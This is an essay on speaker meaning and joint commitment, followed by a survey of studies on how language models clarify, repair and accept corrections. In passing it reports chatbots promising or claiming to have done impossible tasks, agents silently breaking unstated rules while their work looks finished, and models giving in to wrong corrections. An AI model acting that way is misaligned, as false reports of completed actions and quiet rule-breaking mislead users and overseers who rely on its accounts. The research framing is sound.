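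A defender of the constitutive claim would do better to distinguish what Sirl wanted from what he meant. Carassa and Colombetti give a nonverbal example. Bob's dog is in Ann's garden, and Ann comes out of the house with a baseball bat, making sure Bob sees her and hoping he will call the dog back. If he does nothing, she can put the bat in a corner as though that was all she came out to do, and nobody can accuse her of failing to carry out a threat. She has a definite purpose, and Bob may recognise it, but she never commits herself to it. Similarly, Sirl could want the bathroom without having openly asked for it.

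Lies are easier to deal with. A liar conceals only that he doesn't believe what he says, which is consistent with the view that he and his listener settle together what he said.

The accountability claim explains hints best, because it shows why Sirl would hint: he can get the bathroom without anyone being able to say he asked for it. The evidential claim is also tenable, since evidence can mislead, as "Just asking" did. Defenders of the constitutive claim can keep it if they accept that Sirl had a private purpose before Michael answered. But they then have to explain why a purpose definite enough to guide his choice of words is never enough to give those words a meaning.

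Words can have meaning without a response. A message in a bottle means something before anyone finds it, and a will means something even though its author is dead by the time the heirs read it. Someone who overhears a remark on a train can also understand or misunderstand it without responding, as the overhearers did when they tried to identify the director's tangram figures.

One reply is that readers complete the meaning when they respond. This works badly for a will, because two heirs may respond in opposite ways and the author can't accept or correct either response. The more common reply restricts the theory to conversation. Carassa and Colombetti say that a message in a bottle has a speaker meaning but not a jointly produced one, and they don't consider this a serious problem. Elder and Haugh say that overhearers have to rely on their own inferences because they have no turn in which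 to display them.

The restriction is reasonable for a theory of what people jointly treat as meant, but it is odd for a theory of what the speaker meant. Suppose Ann leaves Bob a voicemail saying that the meeting has moved to Thursday. She means something by it without his help. It would be strange if her meaning began to depend on his reply just because he picked up halfway through. The accountability claim also has to change, because we can hold people to what they have written without answering them. Responses therefore can't be the only thing that settles what someone is accountable for.

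### Two meanings instead of one

Carassa and Colombetti try to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing speaker meaning, which depends only on the speaker's communicative intention, from joint meaning. Joint meaning is a joint commitment, in Gilbert's sense, of speaker and hearer to the fact that the speaker has performed a particular communicative act, such as an invitation.

They illustrate the difference with an example in which Albert tells Barbara, "I think I'm going for a walk." He doesn't mean to invite her, but she replies, "Sorry Albert, I'm too busy." He says, "Pity. Well, I'll be back soon." Then she changes her mind and says that her work can wait. By saying "Pity," Albert accepted that he had invited her, so he can't now say that he wanted to walk alone without going back on that, and he owes it to her to act accordingly.

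A joint commitment requires more than both people believing the same thing. Carassa and Colombetti mention a driver with a speeding ticket who asks a police officer whether there is "some way we could take care of the ticket here". Both know that he is proposing a bribe, but if the officer turns out to be honest, the driver can still avoid any joint commitment to having proposed one. A listener can also decline a joint commitment. If George tells Mary that their director is a nut, she can disagree and still acknowledge what he said. But if she says "I didn't hear you" when she obviously did, she declines to be jointly committed to his having said it.

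The distinction removes most of the conflict between Grice and the interactional view. Albert's speaker meaning remained a remark about his plans, but the joint meaning of the same words was an invitation, partly because of Barbara's reply and his "Pity". The constitutive claim is true of joint meaning, but only because Carassa and Colombetti define it as something both people must accept. It does not follow that Barbara changed what Albert had meant when he spoke.

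In *Communication as Commitment Sharing* (2019), the philosopher and linguist Bart Geurts argues that people communicate primarily to negotiate commitments, and only secondarily to convey their beliefs and intentions. In his account, a commitment connects a speaker, a hearer and a proposition. If Albert tells Barbara that the shop is closed, he commits himself to her to acting consistently with that. She can complain if he then asks why she hasn't gone there for milk. If she accepts what he says, they share the commitment and can plan on that basis.

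Albert takes on his commitment by speaking, before Barbara has said anything. Carassa and Colombetti agree that this is true of assertions, although they think a promise needs the other person's acceptance. Albert's words therefore partly determine what he is accountable for. Barbara's response can add to that, as it did with the walk, or give him a chance to withdraw it.

Haugh explains why speakers can be held accountable for meanings they say they never intended. We presume that people who speak are acting as agents and that their words are about something, and we hold them to what they say on that basis, though somewhat less strictly if they are obviously drunk. Because this presumption is general, we don't need to establish a particular intention before we hold a speaker to an implication. The speaker can always dispute the implication, but a denial doesn't automatically succeed.

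A listener's interpretation should not automatically succeed either. If Barbara had taken "I think I'm going for a walk" as a promise to cook dinner, Albert would not owe her dinner, even if he had left the house before she mentioned it. His words could not reasonably mean that, and he would have had no chance to correct her. The same conditions protect Celia, the factory manager, whose workers cannot cancel her order just by hearing it as a request. Both conditions were met when Albert said "Pity", because people do announce walks to invite company, and he could easily have told Barbara that he was only letting her know.

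## How well do language models clarify and repair?

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. As she described in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the machine could register only actions that changed its own state, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. It could not detect what the users said to each other or where they were looking, so it missed almost all of the many signs that they were having trouble. If they misunderstood an instruction but did something that happened to fit the next step of a procedure, the machine displayed the following instruction as if they had understood.

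A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives everything its users type and can ask any question a person could. To deal well with misunderstanding, it has to notice that something is wrong, ask a question that helps, and revise what it said when the user corrects it. A single score can easily mix up these three abilities. Many published results are for models that developers have since replaced, so it matters which models researchers tested and when.

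### What chat logs contain

In an early comparison, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues had models write the next turn in existing dialogues between people. The models produced far fewer grounding acts, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, than the people had.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared logs of people using chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models with dialogues in which a person played the assistant. They checked GPT-4o mini's labels against their own on a small sample, then used it to label the turns.

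Chatbot users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns. The chatbots did so in 2% of theirs, as did people who played the assistant. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the models clarified a third as often as humans, but this compares chatbots with their users and does not show that a chatbot asks less than a person doing the same job. The count of clarifications may also miss some questions, because the researchers at first had trouble telling clarifying questions from follow-up questions, which seek further information. Chatbot users asked about 16 times as many follow-ups as the chatbots did, while people talking to a human assistant asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistant.

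Users corrected the chatbots in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% when the assistant was human. The chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, and the human assistants did so in 5%. People ask chatbots for a much wider range of things than they asked these assistants, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Still, there is more reason for a chatbot to ask questions when it needs correcting this often than there was for the human assistants.

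A user's turn was also more likely to deal with a misunderstanding if the previous turn had dealt with one. In one set of logs, the chance was 12% at the start and 30% after such a turn. In the other, it rose from 8% to 32%. The first misunderstanding may not have caused the second, since a difficult request could cause both.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The logs don't show whether the chatbots missed the trouble or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can test this more directly by giving models requests that nobody could properly answer.

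In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 on 2,600 maths problems without an answer and 2,511 ordinary ones. In one of the unanswerable problems, Faye puts her crayons into 16 rows of −6 crayons each, and the model has to say how many she has. Claude answered −96. The models solved between 85% and 98% of the ordinary problems, but declined to give a number for only 18% (DeepSeek) to 45% (Phi-4) of the unanswerable ones.

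The researchers estimate that 70% of Claude's wrong answers came with a remark about the problem, as did 60% of GPT-4o's and 42% of Phi-4's. These estimates are rough, because the program that looked for such remarks was right only about three-quarters of the time. Even so, the models seem to have noticed problems in many of the questions they went on to answer. People do this too, as when participants moved an object after someone asked them to pick up the "skask". The instructions may have encouraged the models to answer by telling them to put their final answer in a box.

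Speech adds another source of trouble, because part of a recording may be inaudible. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took recordings from two collections of spoken questions and used silence or noise to mask the words that contained the answer. A person would ask the speaker to repeat the missing part. They tested seven models that accept audio, giving a full point for asking about the missing information, half a point for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and nothing for any other answer.

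Gemini 2.5 scored 63 out of 100 on the first collection, where it answered nearly all the intact questions correctly. It scored only 11 on the second, which has longer recordings and harder acoustic conditions. GPT-4o scored 25 on the first and 36 on the second. Most of the open models did worse. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 1 and 5, although it answered 77% and 54% of the intact questions.

A score of 25 could mean that a model asked about the gap a quarter of the time or that it gave a general refusal half the time, so the scores don't show how often models asked. A model that refused everything would score 50 without detecting any gaps. General refusals may explain why Qwen2-Audio scored 38 on the first collection, where it could answer only 5.5% of the intact questions. Very low scores are easier to interpret, because a model that scores 1 almost always answers as if nothing were missing.

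### Asking a useful question

To test whether models ask at the right times, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,740 opening messages in the chat logs. They trained a separate model, a forecaster, to predict from the first message alone how the user would continue. If the user was likely to correct or clarify something later, the chatbot should ask a clarifying question first. If the user was likely to build on the answer, the chatbot should ask a follow-up question, and otherwise it should just answer.

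Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 23% of the time on average, worse than the 33% expected from guessing. They almost always answered instead of asking a question, so they were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

The benchmark expects a clarifying question both for "I need to remove a heart", which clearly needs one, and for "What causes tailbone pain?", where a list of common causes may be more useful. The researchers also found a partial remedy. When the forecaster predicted trouble, they added an instruction to ask, which raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 54%. So the model could produce questions but needed help deciding when to ask them. However, the test favors this remedy because the researchers chose its messages with the same kind of forecaster. It also measures only whether the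 model asked a question, not how good the question was.

More recently, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file might become a request for a suitable summary of it, or might only name the file.

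They also ran each model in four harnesses, the software that controls what information the model receives and passes its commands to the tools. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The average across all four was about one run in seven. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, mostly because of NullClaw, so a model's clarification rate means little unless the harness is also reported.

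How well the agents did depended on what was missing. These figures cover all the runs, including those in which an agent asked a question and got no reply:

| Version of the task | Finished the intended task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

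The last row is the most worrying for users because the work looks finished. But it is weak evidence that the agents failed to notice trouble. If nobody mentions a ban on opening certain files, the instructions may show no sign of a gap. The ambiguous rules are a fairer test, since they give the agent some wording to ask about. The agents followed them in 47% of runs.

Because the agents' questions went unanswered, Huang and colleagues could only estimate how much asking would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average result on the complete version. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the user's reply would supply everything the agent lacked.

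A real user's reply depends on the question the model asks. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models asked generic questions that had little to do with the problem. "Could you give me more details?" is more polite than "Huh?", but the user still has to work out what is unclear.

### Training models to ask

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi pointed out in 2024 that this may discourage clarifying questions. A person comparing a clarifying question with a direct answer sees only the answer's immediate benefit, and prefers the answer as long as it fits the interpretation they have in mind.

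Their method judges a model's first reply by looking one exchange further ahead. For a request with two plausible interpretations, the researchers simulate a user with each interpretation, have that user reply to the model's question, and let the model answer. They then compare the final answers with what each user wanted. A good question can lead to the right answer for both users, while a direct answer can satisfy only one. The model learns to prefer first replies that lead to better final answers, so it can also learn to answer directly when a question wouldn't improve the result.

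Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe a related method. They found that instructions alone were not enough, because models either asked about every request or asked vague questions. They therefore reward each question by how much the user's reply helps a second, unchanging model to predict the correct answer:

reward = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without it)

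In an invented example, a model has to answer Annie's question about which ones were closed, and the second model gives the correct list of roads a probability of 0.2. If the model asks "Do you mean the roads or the shelters?" and Annie says "The roads", the probability might rise to 0.8. The reward is then log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.4 using natural logarithms. If the model instead asks "Can you tell me more?" and Annie says "The closed ones", the probability stays at 0.2 and the reward is zero.

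This teaches the model how to ask. To teach it when to ask, the researchers add a separate reward or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Both parts need information that is available for test questions but often not for real requests. "Write me a cover letter" has no single correct answer, and people may disagree about whether it is ambiguous.

### Using what the user adds

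A clarifying question helps only if the model uses the reply. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on requests that a user, played by another model, revealed in pieces. One of the original requests is a maths problem about a boy, Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the rates and the target of 60 snowballs in later turns.

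The models did 39% worse on average when they got a request in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. They did almost as well as with the undivided request when all the pieces came in a single message, so the division itself was not the cause. The models often answered before they had the necessary facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those early answers.

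Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times, which let them separate a model's best performance from its consistency. They measured best performance by the 90th-percentile score across the runs, and inconsistency by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the user revealed the request in pieces, best performance fell by 16% and the gap more than doubled. So the models could often still solve the problem, but their success on a given attempt was much less predictable.

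Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when it got the whole request at once and 59 when it got the request in pieces. That second score rose to 65 if the user restated everything so far in each turn, and to 77 if the user restated everything once at the end.

Newer models still have this problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in September. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5, 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.22 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.6 Luna improved only modestly on the older GPT-4o.

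They also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the loss. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. The gain was not simply due to a shorter conversation, because repeating the word to match the length of the original replies made no difference. The effect varied greatly between tasks. It helped when models were choosing software commands and hurt when they were writing programs, probably because some earlier replies contained useful work. Most of the loss remained after the earlier replies were removed, so a model's early mistakes seem to explain only part of it.

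The user in these tests never says that the model has misunderstood and never changes the request. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests models with users who do change the request, by revising a detail or switching to a different task partway through. The models lost up to roughly 30% of their accuracy, with the largest loss for DeepSeek V3.2 on database questions. In programming tasks, GPT-5.1 often ran out of the 100 tool calls it was allowed.

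### Revising after a challenge

Lachenmaier and colleagues studied how models respond when a user questions their answer. After each answer to the maths problems, they asked "Are you sure?", "Are you sure that [the answer] is correct?" or "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was never the right answer. They call these turns third-position repair, but the turns are closer to the requests that a listener makes, because the user is querying the model's answer rather than correcting a misunderstanding of the question.

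| Model | Kept a right answer to an ordinary problem | Corrected a wrong answer to an unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% after "Shouldn't it be 36?" |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | About 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 57–69% | 45–52% |

A reliable partner would score highly in both columns. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers to ordinary problems, but also most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected many wrong answers but also abandoned a large share of its right ones, so its revisions are weak evidence that the original answers were wrong. Claude came closest to distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but when the user suggested a number, it answered 36 to 1,127 of the unanswerable problems. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the suggestion.

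The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that a model can be good at resisting bad corrections but bad at accepting good ones, or the reverse. It is a poor guide to current products, since several of these models already had successors. Also, "Are you sure?" only hints that something may be wrong. Annie told Zebrach that she meant the roads, and a model might do better with a correction that specific.

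Users have a harder job when a model misstates what they said earlier. In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) describes a coding session in which he told a model that in some better future "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but that today he needed to get out of a loop. The model agreed and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen reads the reply as turning a commitment he had postponed into something he had rejected. The reply acts as a formulation of what he said, and the session continues from that version unless he objects.

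When he showed the exchange to models from ten families, none identified the reversal without help. He takes this as evidence that such errors are hard for models to detect. But the reply could also be only a suggestion to stop talking about unification for the day, in which case there may have been little for the models to find. He drew both of his main examples from his own sessions and judged all the models' responses himself, so the study can suggest a kind of failure to look for but can't show how common it is.

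## What changes in clarification with an AI system if the exchange settles the meaning?

Researchers who design AI assistants usually assume that the user has a definite intention that the assistant can't observe. The assistant estimates what the user wants and asks a clarifying question if the answer is likely to be useful enough to justify asking. This fits Grice's view, in which the speaker meant something definite before anyone replied. But if the exchange helps to settle what the user meant, the assistant's question may shape that meaning as well as collect a missing fact.

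### Ask, act or show a draft

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the usual model formally. The assistant assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then compares the result it can expect if it acts now with the result it can expect if it hears the answer to a question first:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result now

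The assistant asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it. This depends on how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a wrong action would do and how much effort the question takes.

Suppose Ann tells her assistant to email everyone that "the meeting" has moved, and she has two meetings that week. The assistant has a 30% chance of picking the wrong one. Sending the wrong email would cause her 10 units of trouble, counting both time and annoyance, and answering a question would cause her 1. The assistant could also show her a draft first. If she spots a mistake in it at once, correcting it would cause her 2.

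| What the assistant does | Expected cost to Ann |
|---|---|
| Sends the email | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Asks which meeting she means | 1 |
| Shows her a draft and waits | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |

Asking is better than sending the email straight away, but showing Ann a draft is better still, because 70% of the time she has nothing to correct.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) added corrections like Ann's to the usual model in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They tested their method on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. In a comparison using a small Llama model, only their method needed less clarification overall (questions plus corrections) when the user could correct an answer. They say they still need to test it with real users.

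A real user may miss the mistake. If Ann misses a fraction *m* of the wrong drafts, the expected loss from showing her one is 0.3 × (2(1 − *m*) + 10*m*), or 0.6 + 2.4*m*. This equals the question's loss of 1 when *m* is one-sixth, so the draft is better than the question only if she catches more than five-sixths of the mistakes. The loss from asking a question can vary too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents whose tasks all depend on the same person. A question about one task leaves that person with less attention for the others, so an agent may do better to search for the answer itself.

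### Why a draft can fail

A draft is a next-turn display. It shows Ann how the assistant understood her, just as Zebrach's answer about shelters showed Annie how he had understood her question. If the assistant misunderstood, Ann can reply, "No, I mean the budget meeting." The draft can also reveal a misunderstanding that the assistant did not suspect and so would not have asked about.

Annie could follow what Zebrach said, but people using an AI system may not be able to follow its output. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) studied 18 public accounts of building software with AI. One woman with no programming experience rebuilt her project three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. The code displayed the assistant's understanding of her request, but she couldn't check it. Sato offers this as a possible pattern, since the evidence comes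 from a few people's own accounts. Users who do spot a mistake still need the model to accept their correction, and Lachenmaier and colleagues found that models differ greatly in this.

Showing the user the result also fails when the assistant has already done something it can't undo. Once it has sent the email, Ann's loss from a mistake is 10 again, however quickly she notices it. On a long task, the assistant may take dozens of steps before she sees anything.

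Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much a late clarification helps. They gave agents 84 incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at different points along the way. They reasoned that

value at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

where *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If half of them did, the clarification is worth at most half of what it would have been worth at the start.

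On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time, compared with 80% for agents that had full instructions. Telling them the goal 10% of the way through raised success to 78%. Telling them at 30% raised it only to 50%, and at 70% it made no difference. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but agents that received it near the end did worse than agents that never received it. In programming tasks, rules that arrived 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%, so the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none is too strong. The samples were small.

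An agent with a long or irreversible task should therefore check the goal before it starts. It could show Ann a plan instead of a finished result, but this works only if she can tell from the plan what the agent will do.

### Users who have not decided

The 30% in Ann's example is the chance of misreading something definite. If she asks for a "more cheerful" poster and has no colour in mind, a yellow one cannot be the wrong colour. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models such users. At each turn, the user has some formed intentions and a set of refinements she has not thought of but could adopt. She can't request a refinement until the assistant leads her to adopt it, either by asking about it or by showing her something that includes it.

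Settling a meaning during the exchange differs from changing one's mind. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* distinguishes revealing more of a fixed intention, as when someone looking for a restaurant adds that she is vegan, from revising it, as when she changes the location from New York to Brooklyn. An assistant should add newly revealed details to what it already knows, but when the user revises her intention, it must drop the information she has replaced.

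The usual calculation can be extended to undecided users, because a draft may be worth showing for the ideas it gives them. This does not require the constitutive claim. If Ann sees the yellow poster and likes it, we can say that she started with a vague intention and then formed a more definite one, without saying that her first request meant yellow. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) draws on Bratman's point that people can commit to an end before settling the details, and allows that the user, the system or both may shape the intent that the system acts on. An assistant therefore has good reason to keep track of which details came from Ann and which it suggested.

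### What Ann's "yes" settles

Suppose Ann asks an agent to clear out some old files. It replies, "So I'll delete everything in the archive from before 2024?" and she says yes. She has forgotten that the archive contains signed contracts.

According to the evidential claim, her "yes" is evidence of what she wanted. As in conversations between people, she may have been adopting a version that had not occurred to her, or agreeing without much thought. Her answer is good evidence that she accepts the date, which the agent mentioned, but poor evidence that she wants to lose the contracts, which it didn't mention. The summary does not bind her, because better evidence can override it. If she later says "Not the contracts", the agent should believe her. It should also keep the files recoverable until she has had a reasonable chance to notice they are gone.

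According to the accountability claim, Ann has authorised the deletion whatever she had in mind. This matters most to other people. If a colleague's files disappear, she can't say that the agent acted without permission. But we can hold her only to what the summary could reasonably convey, and only if she had a fair chance to object. An agent that had listed the contents of the archive would have a much stronger case that she approved deleting the contracts. Her approval gives the agent no reason to continue after she tells it to stop. It affects who must make up for the mistake, and she may owe more once others have relied on what she approved.

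The constitutive claim has the most troubling consequence. If Ann's "yes" helped make it true that she meant every file, then "Not the contracts" is a new instruction rather than a correction. The agent's developer could count the deletion as a success, even though the agent chose the words she approved. A defender of the claim can reply that the exchange settled the date and left the contracts open, as the survey interview left open whether a lamp was furniture. But the agent has to either delete the contracts or keep them. If the exchange didn't settle which, something else has to make one choice right, and the obvious candidate is what Ann wanted.

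Under the constitutive claim, the agent also has little guidance on when Ann's meaning is settled. If it is settled as soon as both parties move on, she can no longer correct the agent when it starts work, but if it stays provisional, the agent never has a settled instruction to follow.

Sato proposes that assistants keep a ledger of constraints that the user has confirmed. If the accountability claim is right, the ledger would be a useful record of who agreed to what. If the evidential claim is right, Ann should be able to revise any entry. It is less clear how often people need a ledger to stop a model from dropping a constraint, because models in Sato's tests kept the constraint in all 15 of the basic trials that could be judged.

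### An experiment on clarifying questions

Approvals are weaker evidence if the preceding exchange makes people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 180 participants. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant gave its recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away.

Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference left to the participant. The lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have it done for them. The questions covered preferences in two of the three parts. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of the three that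 each participant saw broke one requirement. For example, a recommended lock might be one that the participant could install herself, as she preferred, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could check the recommendations against them.

| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a response unchanged | 60% | 46% |
| Accepted a correct response | 76% | 61% |
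| Accepted a faulty response | 52% | 39% |
| Average time reviewing a response | 55.0 seconds | 80.7 seconds |
| Named the fault in a faulty response | 30% | 38% |

The differences in acceptance and review time were statistically significant, but the difference in naming the fault was not. Participants who answered questions also felt less need to double-check the assistant's plans and thought it understood their requirements better, although they did not trust it more in general.

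Participants who answered questions accepted a faulty response more often when a question had covered the faulty part (60%) than when none had (43%). They also named the fault less often when a question had covered that part (23% compared with 37%).

Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel they have dealt with that part of the task. In Clark's terms, the participants and the assistant had grounded the preference for self-installation, and the participants may have treated the delivery date as settled too, although nobody had discussed it.

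Another explanation is that people may look less closely at a paragraph that gives them what they asked for. The assistant used participants' answers, so the parts it asked about matched their preferences, while the other parts followed an option chosen at random. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a more personal response. Some of the extra acceptance was a real benefit, since requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% to 11%.

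With the questions, participants accepted correct responses more often by 15 percentage points and faulty ones by 13, so the questions did not clearly make them worse at telling the two apart. Participants seem to have become more willing to accept whatever they received. Accepting more faulty responses would matter if they acted on the recommendations, but nothing depended on their choices here, and they might check a real purchase more carefully.

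We can use these figures to revise Ann's costs, though only as an illustration. If she missed wrong drafts as often as participants without questions accepted faulty responses, showing her a draft would cost about 1.5 and asking would be better. But suppose 30% of the emails also contain some other fault, which again costs 2 if she catches it and 10 if she doesn't. If asking raised the share of these faults she accepts from 39% to 52%, the cost of asking would rise by about 0.3.

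The experiment also suggests that users may approve a result even when they have seen a problem with it. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the fault. Some may have been overstating what they noticed, and others may have thought the fault didn't matter. An assistant therefore can't safely treat approval as a sign that there was no problem.

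### Can an AI system share a commitment?

Ann's "yes" could create a joint meaning with the agent only if the agent can be party to a joint commitment. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) sets a demanding standard for this, since it holds that people who act together owe it to each other not to leave early without agreement. Merely continuing until it finishes does not show that the agent owes Ann anything.

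One way to meet the standard is to design systems that behave as a committed party would. Salice and Michael (2017), in *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, explore how designers might enable robots to take part in commitments with people, partly because commitments make it easier to plan and coordinate. More recent work treats a commitment as something a debtor owes a creditor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that standing, not rank, should decide who can release an agent from a promise. If an agent has promised Bob a report, Bob's manager can't cancel the promise just by outranking him. An agent that followed this rule would meet part of what Gilbert requires, because it could not drop its promise at will.

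Current AI systems often say they will do something without being committed to doing it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) tested chatbots on requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't do this. With no tools and no information about what they could do, four small models promised to do the impossible, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9% of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, but it also judged the responses. Even with a suitable tool, every model sometimes promised to act and then didn't use the tool.

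A developer can fix these failures with a scheduler and better training. The philosophical objection is that a system could always do what it said it would do and still not have promised anything. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that a cooperative speaker respects the other person, which involves giving proper weight to that person's goals when deciding what to say, and that people who receive this respect in a shared activity ought to return it. Almotahari thinks we owe current language models no such respect, and concludes that they don't have it for us and so are not cooperative speakers. A critic could accept that we owe them no respect but deny that the conclusion follows, because a system might track Ann's goals well enough to cooperate with her without having the kind of standing that would make her owe it respect in return.

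*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to undertake a commitment that others then track. A model's output can lead people to attribute commitments to it, but the model does not undertake them or hold people to theirs. This describes Ann's position fairly well. She may feel that the agent has promised her something, and it can apologise if it fails, but it loses nothing by failing.

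Almotahari quotes a reply by Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the same thing from both. But they can complain to the airport in both cases, which suggests that the airport takes responsibility for the announcement whoever or whatever produces it. The example supports the view that a computer can speak for an organisation better than it supports the view that it makes commitments of its own.

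A speaker can also converse without sharing a commitment, as two-year-olds seem to do. Users may do most of the coordinating for an AI system, as adults probably do for young children. The comparison is limited because adults expect children to become accountable as they grow up. *Acting with AI* (2026), which concerns legal liability, argues that current systems create a "functional illusion" of shared activity without meeting Bratman's conditions. It uses this gap between apparent and actual shared activity to ask who should be responsible for the resulting harm.

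Clarification can work without an answer to the philosophical question. The agent can show Ann how it understood her, and she can correct it, even if the agent owes her nothing. But if her "yes" to the summary binds her to the deletion and nobody is responsible for what the agent told her, she is worse off than she would be with a human assistant. The company that provides the agent should therefore take responsibility for the summary before relying on her approval.
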